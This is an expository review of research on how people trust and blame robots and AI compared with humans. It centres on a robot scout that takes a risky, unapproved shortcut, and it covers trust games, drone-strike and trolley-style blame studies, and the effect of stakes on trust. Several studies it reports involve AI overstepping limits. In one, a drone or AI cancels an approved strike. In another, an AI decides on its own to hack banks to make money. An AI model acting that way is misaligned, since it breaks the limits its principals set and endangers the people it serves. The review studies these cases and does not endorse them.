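It is also uncertain whether a lower opinion of a guide's benevolence changes what people do. The students liked the guide less after the choice than after the error. But when Kox and colleagues asked whether they would take the guide on another mission, the answers did not differ significantly. They averaged about 2.5 after the choice and 3.0 after the error, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points on the difference. The students may well have been more reluctant after the choice, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

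Soldiers might have reacted less strongly than these students. Kox and colleagues point out that military training may teach people to put the mission before their own safety, which would make the guide's reasoning easier to accept.

### Why the null result for robots is weak

Kox and colleagues did not find that people forgave a human more readily for the error and a robot more readily for the choice. They had expected this pattern because earlier work suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. On average, the two guides' ratings were almost identical (p = 0.88). Both guides ended with a benevolence rating of 2.7 after the choice and 3.8 after the error.

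The groups were too small for these numbers to be strong evidence that people treat robots and humans alike. With 22 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.85 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the final benevolence ratings, that is nearly one point on the five-point scale, slightly more than the explosion lowered them.

The most important comparison, between the robot's drop in benevolence and the human's, is even less precise. Both guides were rated 1.1 points lower for the choice than for the error, so the estimated difference between their drops is zero. Given how much individual answers varied, the margin of error on that estimate is about 0.8 points. The experiment would probably have missed a true drop of 1.4 points for a human and 0.8 for a robot, or the reverse.

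The human guide may also not have seemed very human. Both guides were figures on a screen that gave the same short messages and could not hold a conversation. Students rated the soldier's human-likeness at 2.7 out of 5 and the robot's at 2.2. The difference was statistically significant, but the soldier still scored below the middle of the scale, which makes it a poor stand-in for a human teammate. Kox and colleagues give the limited interaction as a likely reason for the null result. Using similar figures did keep differences in behaviour from distorting the comparison.

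The experiment gives good evidence that people judge a deliberate risk differently from an error, but only weak evidence that they judge humans and robots the same. Still, people probably don't react to a robot's deliberate risk in a completely different way, for example by treating it as just another malfunction. Students who had the robot thought it less benevolent after the choice, just as the others did with the soldier.

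### Lending money to a robot

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) reports another comparison, in which 44 people acted as bankers with real money. Each received $50 and, in each of five rounds, lent between $1 and $13 to a partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes. The loan grew or shrank depending on how well the partner did, and the partner then decided how much to send back. The partner was either a person or a Nao, a small humanoid robot that sat on the participant's desk.

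The partner played well and honestly at first. In the third and fourth rounds, it let the banker down in one of three ways:

- **Ability:** it ran into buildings and searched areas that had no boxes.
- **Benevolence:** it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share.
- **Integrity:** it collected plenty of boxes but sent back less than it had promised.

The banker got back the same reduced amount in all three cases. Ratings of the partner fell after each kind of violation, and poor play lowered perceived ability the most. None of the ratings differed significantly between human and robot partners. Participants lent similar amounts to both at first, but after the violations they cut their loans to the human more than to the robot.

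Alarcon and colleagues had predicted the opposite for poor play and broken promises. They suggest that participants expected the robot to earn them more in later rounds, or that people don't see a robot as capable of betrayal. The result may also reflect the experiment's setup, because the robot moved and talked beside the participant for the whole session, while the human went to another room after a brief introduction. A robot also has no use for money, so participants may not have known how to interpret its decision to keep it.

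Two kinds of partner and three kinds of violation split the sample into six groups of only about seven people each, and Alarcon and colleagues call the study underpowered. At most, it shows that a robot that lets people down does not always lose more trust than a human who does the same.

The game included a breach much closer to the scout's short cut, but no participant experienced it. Before each round, the partner announced one of three levels of risk:

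| Announced risk | What a $10 loan could become |
|---|---|
| Low | $7.50 to $15 |
| Moderate | $5 to $20 |
| High | $0 to $30 |

Participants knew that the partner could secretly change the risk level after receiving the loan. A partner that announced moderate risk and then switched to high would be gambling with someone else's money without permission, possibly for the benefit of both, which is almost exactly an unapproved deviation. But the experimenters had the partner choose moderate risk every time and never change it, so the game tested reactions to incompetence, selfishness and broken promises but not to unapproved risk.

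### Do people punish robots for incompetence and humans for bad intent?

The same Air Force group has used this game in several other experiments, with conflicting results. In the earliest, *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (2021), the partner sent back less than promised. The change in people's trust did not differ significantly between a human partner and a humanlike robot.

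*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises this experiment and three later ones. One of these took place in person and used all three violations. The robot's overall trustworthiness fell more than the human's after poor play and selfish play, but about as much after a broken promise. In a later online version, however, poor play lowered the human's trustworthiness more than the robot's.

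Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, found that ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity differed between human and robot partners, but found no difference in behaviour during the game.

The clearest support for separate standards comes from *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024). People's positive mood fell more when a robot played badly than when a human did, and more when a human was selfish or broke a promise than when a robot did. Kox and colleagues cite this as evidence that people judge robots more negatively for failures of ability and humans more negatively for bad intentions. But the study measured how people felt, and someone can be more upset when a human cheats than when a robot does, yet trust both equally little.

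| Experiment | After poor play | After selfishness or a broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| First trust game (2021) | Not tested | No difference |
| Ratings in the 2022 game | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| In-person game in Alarcon's summary | Robot lost more | Robot lost more for selfishness, no difference for a broken promise |
| Online game in Alarcon's summary | Human lost more | No difference for a broken promise |
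| Mood (2024) | Robot lowered mood more | Human lowered mood more |

Alarcon proposes an explanation for part of this pattern. When a partner breaks a promise, the banker sees only that the money is missing, but the banker watches poor or selfish play as it happens. Watching it may bring to mind beliefs the banker already holds about machines, such as that they should work perfectly. In the online experiment, participants who thought of automation in all-or-nothing terms lowered their opinion of a robot's benevolence more after a violation.

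This theory predicts a difference between human and robot guides in the patrol experiment, because both explanations told students exactly what had gone wrong. The experiment found no such difference, although it could have missed one. The theory also does not explain why poor play counted against the robot in person and against the human online. Perhaps a robot on the desk raises expectations that one on a screen does not. Or perhaps the effect of partner type is small, and its direction varies by chance from one sample to the next. With so many combinations of partner, violation and measure, a few significant results are likely even if people treat humans and robots alike.

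The results for broken promises are the most consistent, with no difference between human and robot partners in three of the experiments. The other results don't justify a firm rule that people punish robots for incompetence and humans for bad intent. Even if the rule held, it would not apply to the scout, because a calculated risk taken for the team is neither incompetent nor selfish.

Results from the trust games and the patrol experiment also differ on which kind of failure people judge more harshly. In one online game with only human partners, poor play lowered both ratings and loans more than selfishness or broken promises did, although all three cost the banker the same amount. Students in the patrol experiment forgave failures caused by the weak sensor more readily than those caused by the deliberate choice.

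One reason may be that no one in the game explained or apologised. The patrol guide's perceived ability also suffered most at first, until its explanations shifted attention to its motives. The two tasks also require different things of a partner. A banker can profit from a selfish partner who plays well, but has little to gain from a generous one who cannot find any boxes. Someone walking through a minefield needs a guide who can find explosives and wants to avoid them. Good intentions may matter in money games too, however. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, which used a trust game with about 400 people, found that people trusted AI agents less when they seemed cold.

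### Does it matter that a machine has nothing to lose?

Kox and colleagues suggest that people in some earlier studies may have viewed risky choices by machines more negatively than those by humans because a robot, unlike a human guide, cannot suffer or die on a dangerous route. This explanation draws on *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, in which Greenberg and Marble argue that researchers often leave out vulnerability when they apply ideas about human teams to machines. For their own experiment, though, Kox and colleagues had predicted that the deliberate choice would do more lasting damage to trust in the human guide.

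Daus (2021), in *Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction*, explains why shared danger builds trust. The crew of a small boat in a storm can trust each other not to sink it, because anyone who endangers the others also endangers themselves. Both parties have to be vulnerable to the same event, so a general's risk of catching a cold gives a soldier under fire no such reason for trust.

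Shared danger also gives the soldier information. A scout who thinks about the risk to itself will take the short track only if

extra chance of an explosion × cost of the explosion to the scout < value of the time saved

Suppose that, to save an hour, a human scout would accept at most an extra 1 in 500 chance of being blown up. If the scout knows the ground and takes the short track, the soldier can infer that the extra danger is below that level. If an explosion would be only a hundredth as bad for a robot, because engineers can replace its leg, the robot would accept an extra chance of up to 1 in 5, so the soldier learns almost nothing about the danger from seeing it walk ahead.

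In the earlier example, the short track added 1 in 250 to the chance of an explosion. This human scout would refuse that track, while a robot that counted only damage to itself would take it.

Designers can correct this by programming the robot to assign a penalty to the soldier's injuries. The robot could then be more careful than a human, since some people are reckless with their own lives and others care less about the person behind them. But the soldier would have to trust the size of the penalty the designers chose, while he needs no assurance that a human scout fears explosives.

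The people behind the machine can also share the risk in a different form. Daus gives the example of a failed treatment, which harms the patient's health and may end the doctor's career. A manufacturer that had to pay for every injury caused by a reckless short cut would have a similar stake in a soldier's safety. This might not reassure a soldier on patrol, who could lose a leg when the manufacturer would lose only money.

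Having nothing to lose can sometimes count in a machine's favour. A human scout may take a short cut because they are tired or frightened, or want to impress an officer. A robot has none of these motives, so its choice may look more like a judgement about the mission. The same reasoning could explain why bankers kept lending more to the robot after it let them down, since it had no reason to want their money. If this is right, we would expect people to be more suspicious of a robot when they worry about carelessness with their safety, and of a human when they worry about cheating. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

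There is little evidence on whether a machine's lack of vulnerability affects trust. Hannibal (2023), in *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, noted that nobody had yet thoroughly investigated the link between vulnerability and trust in robots. Hannibal and Weiss (2022), in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that robots do have vulnerabilities, and that considering these would help explain why people trust robots.

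Making a robot act vulnerable is an uncertain remedy. Daus cites research in which robots that expressed vulnerability gained trust. But *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch* reports an experiment in which 152 people judged humans and a robot that were either comforting someone or expressing vulnerability. The participants found the robot less trustworthy than the humans, especially when it was the vulnerable one. A robot scout that claimed to be afraid of explosives would also mislead the soldier about how much it had to lose.

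People may trust a machine without believing it has feelings. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* separates a machine's apparent capacity to feel (experience) from its apparent capacity to plan and act (agency). As the title indicates, perceived agency affected trust, while perceived experience affected how altruistically people behaved.

The patrol experiment could not test the argument about vulnerability, because neither guide was in danger. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that virtual figures make the difference in risk less tangible. The students with a human guide had met the person who would control the soldier from another room, so they knew that an explosion could not hurt their partner.

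A better experiment would compare a human who walks ahead, a human who steers a robot from a safe place, and a robot that chooses its own route. All three would take the same risk and give the same explanation. If shared danger matters, people should judge the human in the safe place more like the robot than like the human who walks ahead. If they judge both humans alike, something else about machines must explain any difference in how they judge the robot.

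## Are humans and machines blamed differently for the same risky choice?

Trust concerns what a teammate will do next, while blame concerns what it has already done. One soldier might forgive the scout for its detour but refuse to follow it again. Another might blame it but keep following it because it is usually right. Most research comparing blame for humans and machines uses short written stories. Each reader gets a story with either a human or a machine in the main role, then judges the decision.

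### Four judgments about one decision

Suppose a drone pilot has approval to fire a missile at terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing. A child walks into the blast zone, and the pilot cancels the strike. A reader can judge this in at least four ways.

| Judgment | Question about the pilot |
|---|---|
| Obligation | What should the pilot do? |
| Wrongness | Was it morally wrong to cancel? |
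| Blame | How much blame does the pilot deserve for cancelling? |
| Authority | Should the pilot be making this decision at all? |

A reader might think that the pilot should have fired but deserves little blame for cancelling, because the mistake was understandable. Another might approve of what a machine did in the pilot's place but object that nobody should have let it decide.

People can give different answers to questions that sound alike. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 US adults about killing one miner to save four, and 89 said this was morally impermissible but should happen anyway. Some studies of humans and machines therefore seem to disagree only because their questions differed.

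### A pilot, a drone and an AI

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) used a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky* about whether to launch a missile strike that would endanger a child, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Each of the 720 people recruited online read one of six versions, in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the strike or cancelled it. Military and legal commanders had approved the strike in every version, so cancelling it was an unapproved deviation.

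Only 22% of readers called the decision they read about morally wrong, but which decision they objected to depended on who had made it.

| Share who called it wrong | Cancelled | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Blame, rated from 0 to 100, followed the same pattern. Readers blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less for launching (by 0.16). They treated the drone and the AI alike. The differences are small, but they suggest that people are harder on a human who abandons an approved plan than on a machine that does the same.

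Malle and his co-authors considered two explanations. People might think that a human has a stronger duty to launch, or they might see the duty as equal but accept different excuses for not launching. In two further studies, they asked participants what the pilot, drone or AI should do before revealing what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, 83% the AI and 80% the drone. The second study, with 549 people, again found that the pilot got relatively more blame than the AI for cancelling. Since participants gave all three the same duty, the researchers concluded that people must accept different excuses from humans and machines.

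Most readers disagreed with the decision to cancel, so the experiment mainly measures blame for a deviation that people thought was mistaken. If they had agreed with it, they might have judged the human and the machine more similarly or more differently.

The figures also leave out readers who denied that a machine could be a moral agent. The researchers identified them by searching their explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine". This excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of the excluded readers had assigned the machine little or no blame. According to Malle and colleagues, including them would lower the machines' average blame without changing the comparison between cancelling and launching. That is plausible, because someone who never blames a machine will blame it equally for either choice.

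But the exclusions mean the result describes only people who accept machines as moral agents. They also made the groups less comparable, because readers who doubted that machines are moral agents stayed in the study if they got the story about the pilot.

### Does the chain of command explain it?

The researchers suggest that blame differs because people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command and a machine as more independent. The commanders' approval therefore helps to excuse a pilot who launches and makes it harder to excuse one who cancels, but it affects the machine's blame less. People who see a pilot as bound to obey have a stricter view than the Army's own doctrine, which calls for subordinates to use initiative when the situation changes.

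The third study, with 556 people, tested this explanation in two ways. First, it called the drone "autonomous" only once, to make it seem less independent. The difference between the drone and the pilot shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Second, it described a pilot who checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. This pilot got only 8.5 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points more for an ordinary pilot.

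Both results fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. The comparable difference for the AI in the second study was 0.26 standard deviations. With samples of this size, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17, so dropping the word "autonomous" may have had no effect. The effect of giving the pilot full authority narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). It also has another possible explanation. Once commanders have left the choice to the pilot, he no longer deviates from anything by cancelling, and people may put less blame on anyone who has permission, whether or not they think about hierarchy.

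*Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* provides some further support. It used 18 stories of human wrongdoing, rewritten with a machine as the culprit. Readers were less likely to see the machine's act as subversion or oppression, the two kinds of wrongdoing most closely tied to hierarchy. But they also blamed machines less for every kind of wrongdoing, which a chain of command cannot fully explain.

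*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later summary of this research, relies more on imagination to explain the difference in blame. In its account, people can picture what a human went through when deciding, and that suggests justifications to them. They cannot picture a machine's experience, so they grant it fewer justifications. This does not fit the strike results very well. A pilot's horror at killing a child is easy to imagine and should excuse cancelling, yet people blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling. The account still leads to the useful advice that a machine should state its justification, because people will not supply one for it.

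### The runaway mine train

The strike studies did not support the popular idea that people want machines to be more willing than humans to sacrifice one person for the greater good. That idea comes largely from an earlier experiment by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*. In its story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

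In a dilemma reviewed in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, a robot or a human repairman could switch a train, sacrificing someone. Readers found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the repairman, and fewer called it wrong when the robot did it. They blamed the repairman considerably more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for switching it. In three follow-up studies, Malle and Scheutz found in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that robots got more blame for inaction than for action, while humans got more blame for action.

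The difference in blame has held up better than the difference in obligations. Chen and Xie describe a 2025 paper by Malle and colleagues on thirteen studies of such dilemmas. People held humans and robots to similar norms, but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Chen and Xie's own experiment, which used the mine story in August 2025, also found almost no difference in norms. In it, 71.1% of readers thought it was permissible for the repairman to switch the train, and the same share thought so about the robot.

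The mine and missile stories seem to give opposite results. People are relatively lenient towards a human who lets the train run on, but relatively harsh towards a human who holds back a missile. One way to reconcile them is to consider what would have happened anyway. The train is already heading for the wall and the commanders have already approved the missile, so switching the train or cancelling the missile changes the course of events. In both stories, the human gets relatively more blame than the machine for making that change.

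If that is what the two stories have in common, people judge a human's deviations more strictly than a machine's, even without a chain of command. But these experiments weren't designed to test this, and the stories differ in many other ways.

People also judge machines on more than the number of lives they save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people judged human lifeguards in such stories no more harshly for one choice than for the other, so they seem to have allowed the humans more discretion.

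### When the programmers come into view

Chen and Xie added two versions of the mine story. In one, readers judged a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, and in the other, they judged the engineers for programming it. About 250 people read each version.

| Who readers judged | Switching is permissible | Should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
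| Robot, with programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval fell by eight to thirteen percentage points when the story reminded readers that somebody programs robots. The drop is clearer in comparison with the robot described without this reminder than with the repairman, where some of the differences could be due to chance.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that a repairman makes one terrible decision under pressure, while engineers have time to reflect and their program sets a rule for every future case. The second is that mentioning the engineers may remind people that they object to giving a machine such a decision at all. In written comments, 12.4% of readers mainly objected that robots lack moral agency when the robot story mentioned programmers, compared with 7.6% when it didn't.

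The experiment did not measure blame, but it suggests that during an inquiry, people might at first judge the robot scout's short cut as they would a soldier's. They might judge it more strictly once they learned that engineers had chosen how much danger to the soldier an hour of daylight was worth.

### Should a machine decide at all?

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) studied who should have the authority to decide. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make a life-and-death decision. The rating combined three questions about whether the decision-maker was appropriate, should be the one to decide, and ought to be forbidden from deciding.

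| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery after which a child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Another experiment included a successful drone strike, which killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. Readers gave the colonel an average rating of 3.53 and the computer 1.90 across successful and failed strikes. People therefore object to machines for reasons beyond expecting them to decide badly.

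Readers saw the machines as less able to think than humans and almost unable to feel. In most of the studies, these perceptions statistically accounted for much or all of the gap. But when Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, acceptance did not rise significantly, perhaps because some people found an emotional machine unsettling.

A higher success rate made people favor a computer only when they could compare it with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of readers chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. When each reader rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. Similarly, a soldier who has only worked with a robot scout might not be swayed by its safety record without also seeing the record of human scouts.

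These results are compatible with the strike studies. Someone can believe that an AI should launch the strike if the decision is left to it, and also that it should never have been given the decision. Many of the participants whom Malle and colleagues excluded for saying that a machine cannot be a moral agent may have held the second belief. If so, excluding them hides an objection that matters a great deal to anyone deploying such a machine.

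The aversion is also weaker when the machine only advises. In a further study by Bigman and Gray, 64 of 100 readers wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide. In the scout example, the equivalent would be a robot that recommends the short track and leaves the choice to the soldier.

In the largest set of experiments on this question, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 5,837 people, mostly about unconscious patients, reported in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when the decision came from an AI doctor than from a human one, and it made no difference whether the AI decided or only recommended.

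The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support going or actively ended the patient's life, for instance by giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's request. In both situations, readers approved equally of human and AI doctors. Laakasuo and colleagues traced part of the gap to beliefs that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself.

The second exception is surprising, because an injection seems more drastic than withdrawing treatment. The patient's wishes may explain it. An AI that carries out a request is acting on someone else's decision, whereas one that withdraws life support from an unconscious patient is making its own. If so, people object less to a machine taking part in a death than to a machine choosing it, and they would object more to a dangerous route that a robot scout chose itself than to an equally dangerous one that the soldier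 had asked for.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which readers accepted human nurses, but not machine ones, medicating a patient by force. Yet they accepted both kinds of nurse disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. If readers had a general aversion to machine decisions, they would have judged the disobedient machine more harshly too. People seem readier to let a machine refrain from harming someone than to let it impose something on them, much as stop-work rules let a junior worker halt a job but not restart it.

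### Intentions and results

César Hidalgo and colleagues have proposed a more general rule, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If it is right, people would blame a machine more than a human for a justified deviation that ended badly. A human scout who took the short track for a good reason would get some credit for the reason even if a mine went off, while people would judge a robot by the outcome. A robot whose reckless short cut succeeded would also escape criticism that a human would face.

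Reactions to accidents and to discrimination fit this rule. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023), a review, reports that people find a crash more severe and less acceptable, and assign more blame, when a self-driving car causes it than when a human driver does. But people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does. The review suggests that this is because people suspect humans, but not machines, of discriminating intentionally. By the same logic, a human driver can say that a crash was an accident, but this excuse doesn't apply to a car because it has no intentions.

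Other evidence counts against a strict version of the rule. In Bigman and Gray's drone experiment, success made the decision more acceptable whether the colonel or the computer made it, and the size of the improvement did not differ significantly between the two. That study measured acceptability, so the result might not hold for blame. In the simulated patrol, students also distinguished a robot's deliberate risk from its error even though the explosion was the same each time, so they cared about more than the robot's results.

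How people judge a machine may depend on what they think it can do. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judged a machine more like a human when they saw more agency in it. Intentions would then matter more for a scout that plans its own route than for a lane-keeping system, and more for future scouts than for those in older experiments.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* cites some studies in which people judged machines less harshly than humans, and others in which they blamed machines as much or more. It concludes that much depends on context.

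### Dividing blame within a team

When a scout leads a soldier into an explosion, both may share the blame, because the soldier set the goal and followed the route the scout chose. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested a similar division of roles. In one story, a person told an AI to generate money, and the AI decided by itself to hack banks. In another, the AI gave the instruction and the person decided on the hacking. Readers put more blame on the one that did the hacking, whether human or AI.

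This is a failure of goal-based delegation, and readers held whoever chose the method more responsible than whoever set the goal. But hacking banks is plainly criminal, and nobody would expect it from a request to make money. A soldier who says "get us to the ridge before dark" has given the scout a reason to hurry, so readers might divide the blame for a dangerous shortcut more evenly.

People can also blame the human more than the machine when both contribute to a failure. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people typically blame the driver most when a partly automated car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, but blame a fully self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. The researchers do not know why the pattern reverses, and nearly all the evidence concerns driving. A soldier who could have called the robot back but didn't might be blamed more than the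 robot for the short cut.

People who follow bad advice may not escape punishment by blaming the adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could use points worth real money to punish decision-makers who had taken advice. They punished people equally whether the advice came from a human or an AI. When the decision-maker followed the advice, participants held human advisers more responsible than AI ones, although the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

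In all of these studies, outsiders assigned the blame. Gall and Stanton (2024) studied blame by team members instead, in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. Thirty-one participants played 24 short rounds of an air-traffic game, guiding aircraft past a danger zone. An AI teammate recommended routes and was wrong equally often in every round. Participants held a two-star rank, while the AI had one, two or three stars and looked either human or mechanical. After each round, participants rated how much the AI was to blame for the team's errors.

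On a seven-point scale, participants blamed high-ranking human-like teammates (three stars) 0.62 points more than low-ranking ones (one star). In difficult rounds, the gap was 0.92 points. Gall and Stanton compare this with research on people, in which a boss gets more blame than an employee for a failure they share. Blame for mechanical teammates showed no such difference by rank. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations from low-ranking teammates than from high-ranking ones, which the researchers had not expected.

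Rank may not have caused these differences. Participants rated all six teammates almost the same on a scale from leader to follower, between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7, so they may barely have noticed the stars. The trust results also look more certain than they are, because the 8,195 responses came from only 31 people, and the game counted it as distrust when a busy player ignored advice. Most importantly, every teammate was an AI, so the experiment can show whether people blame some machines more than others, but not whether they would have blamed a human differently.

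### Onlookers and teammates

Except in Gall and Stanton's study, participants read about a pilot, a doctor or a repairman whose decisions could not affect them. The findings are therefore most relevant to people who judge a decision from a distance, such as senior officers, accident investigators, jurors and the public.

A teammate's position differs from a reader's in ways that could increase or reduce blame. The soldier behind the scout was in danger, which may make forgiveness harder. The soldier may also want to avoid a share of the blame. Gall and Stanton cite earlier experiments in which people working with a robot took more responsibility for a failure when the robot was their subordinate or peer, but put more on the robot when it was their supervisor. A reader also learns the whole story at once, whereas the soldier sees only a turn onto another track at dusk and may never learn why.

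The patrol experiment and the trust games gave people human and machine partners, but they measured trust and perceived trustworthiness rather than blame. None of these studies measured how much people blamed a human or machine teammate for an unapproved deviation that had put them at risk. Based on the evidence from onlookers, an officer reading the incident report might blame a human scout slightly more than a robot for leaving the agreed route, but might also question the decision to let a robot choose the route. A soldier who was there could disagree with the officer on both points.

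## How do the stakes and the machine's appetite for risk affect trust?

A soldier's willingness to follow a robot scout depends partly on how much there is to lose. It may also depend on the robot's appetite for risk, meaning how much safety it gives up to save time. Most experiments have varied only the stakes or only the machine's appetite for risk, so there is little evidence on how the two combine.

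### When people have more to lose

Higher stakes could help people calibrate their trust in an AI. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reasons that people with more to lose think harder, so they should catch more of the AI's mistakes and follow fewer of them. Catching mistakes may also make them trust the AI less.

Experimenters can't expose participants to real danger, so some make them risk money instead. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report of a programme funded by the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 30 people each received $50. For seven minutes they used four drones to keep enemies out of a no-fly zone, while an autonomous teammate with four more drones guarded the area next to theirs. People who scored too low lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other.

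Participants could leave the teammate's area alone or intervene by sending their own drones into it. Shaw treated intervening as a sign of low trust, and participants intervened more when they stood to lose $40.

The scoring rules show when an intervention made sense. For the more valuable enemies, the participant gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed one in its own area and 30 points for destroying it there personally, and lost 30 if it got through. If q is the chance that the teammate would have destroyed the enemy, leaving it alone was worth on average

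50q − 30(1 − q) = 80q − 30

A successful intervention was worth 30, so the two options were equal at q = 0.75. The break-even point was the same for the less valuable enemies. Participants therefore gained by intervening only if they expected the teammate to miss more than a quarter of the enemies, even without counting what their drones could have done at home.

This calculation leaves out the money. People with $40 at stake may have trusted the teammate less, or trusted it equally and worked harder to be safe. They let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher, and Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on a machine when the stakes are high. Their caution had some basis, though, because more enemies got through in the teammate's area than in their own.

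Satterfield's (2016) dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, which Shaw supervised, appears to cover the same experiment. Satterfield found mixed evidence that trust falls as risk rises, and clearer evidence that trust falls after people see automation fail in training.

In a virtual-reality experiment, 65 people had to diagnose the atmosphere on an imaginary planet before crossing a ramp that could break, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. About half of them had an automated aid that gave a complete diagnosis, which the experimenters had asked them to verify. These participants checked the diagnosis more thoroughly at 70 metres but rated their trust in the aid about the same at both heights, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect of the stakes.

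The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), higher stakes did not detectably change how much AI advice discouraged people from admitting ignorance. But higher stakes did lower the confidence of people who had the advice, relative to people without it.

### Pilots choosing where to land

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues varied both the risk and how much an automated planner explained. At a NASA research centre, 12 airline pilots played ground operators who had to find alternative airports for six aircraft at a time. The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. The best runway offered an 80% to 100% chance of landing at the first attempt for half of the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the rest. A failed attempt meant abandoning the approach, which is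 much less serious than a crash.

Depending on the scenario, the planner showed its recommendation alone, with the chance of success, or with both the chance of success and its reasons. The researchers recorded how often pilots looked into other airports.

| Planner's display | Low-risk aircraft | High-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| Chance of success added | 38% | 76% |
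| Chance of success and reasons added | 37% | 78% |

The pilots varied their searching with the risk only when the planner displayed the risk. They then accepted many low-risk recommendations without looking further, but kept searching when the risk was high. They also followed the planner less often for high-risk aircraft (73% to 86% of the time, depending on the display) than for low-risk ones (79% to 95%).

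Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best runway. However, pilots had more to gain from searching when the risk was high. If the recommended runway offers a 95% chance of success, another can be at most five percentage points better, but if it offers 50%, another could be up to 50 points better. A pilot who trusted the planner equally in both cases might still search harder in the second.

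Pilots gave the highest trust ratings when the planner explained its reasons. But when they could already see the chance of success, adding the reasons made no significant difference to how often they checked the planner's information or looked for alternatives. The pilots rated their trust only once for each kind of display, after handling both high-risk and low-risk aircraft, so the ratings cannot show whether risk affected trust.

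A robot can also use differences in stakes to build trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people were more likely to stop a robot from handling a fragile object if they had too little trust in it. A robot that accounted for this moved bottles first and a glass last. People stopped it from moving the glass 71% less often than they stopped a robot that did not account for trust. But moving a bottle safely is weak evidence that a robot can handle a glass, so this strategy could also produce overtrust.

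### Skill and intentions under danger

Historical case studies suggest that high risk can separate confidence in a teammate's skill from trust in its intentions. In ordinary work the two usually go together, and both make people more willing to rely on the teammate. In serious danger they can have opposite effects, because a skilled person who means harm can do more of it. During the war in Afghanistan, for example, some Afghan soldiers and police attacked the foreign troops they worked with. Those troops had reason to rely on an ally who was a good marksman, but also more reason to fear him if they thought he might attack them.

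A robot scout can raise the same problem without being hostile. If it gives too little weight to the soldier's safety, improving its route planner may only help it find more shortcuts that the soldier would refuse.

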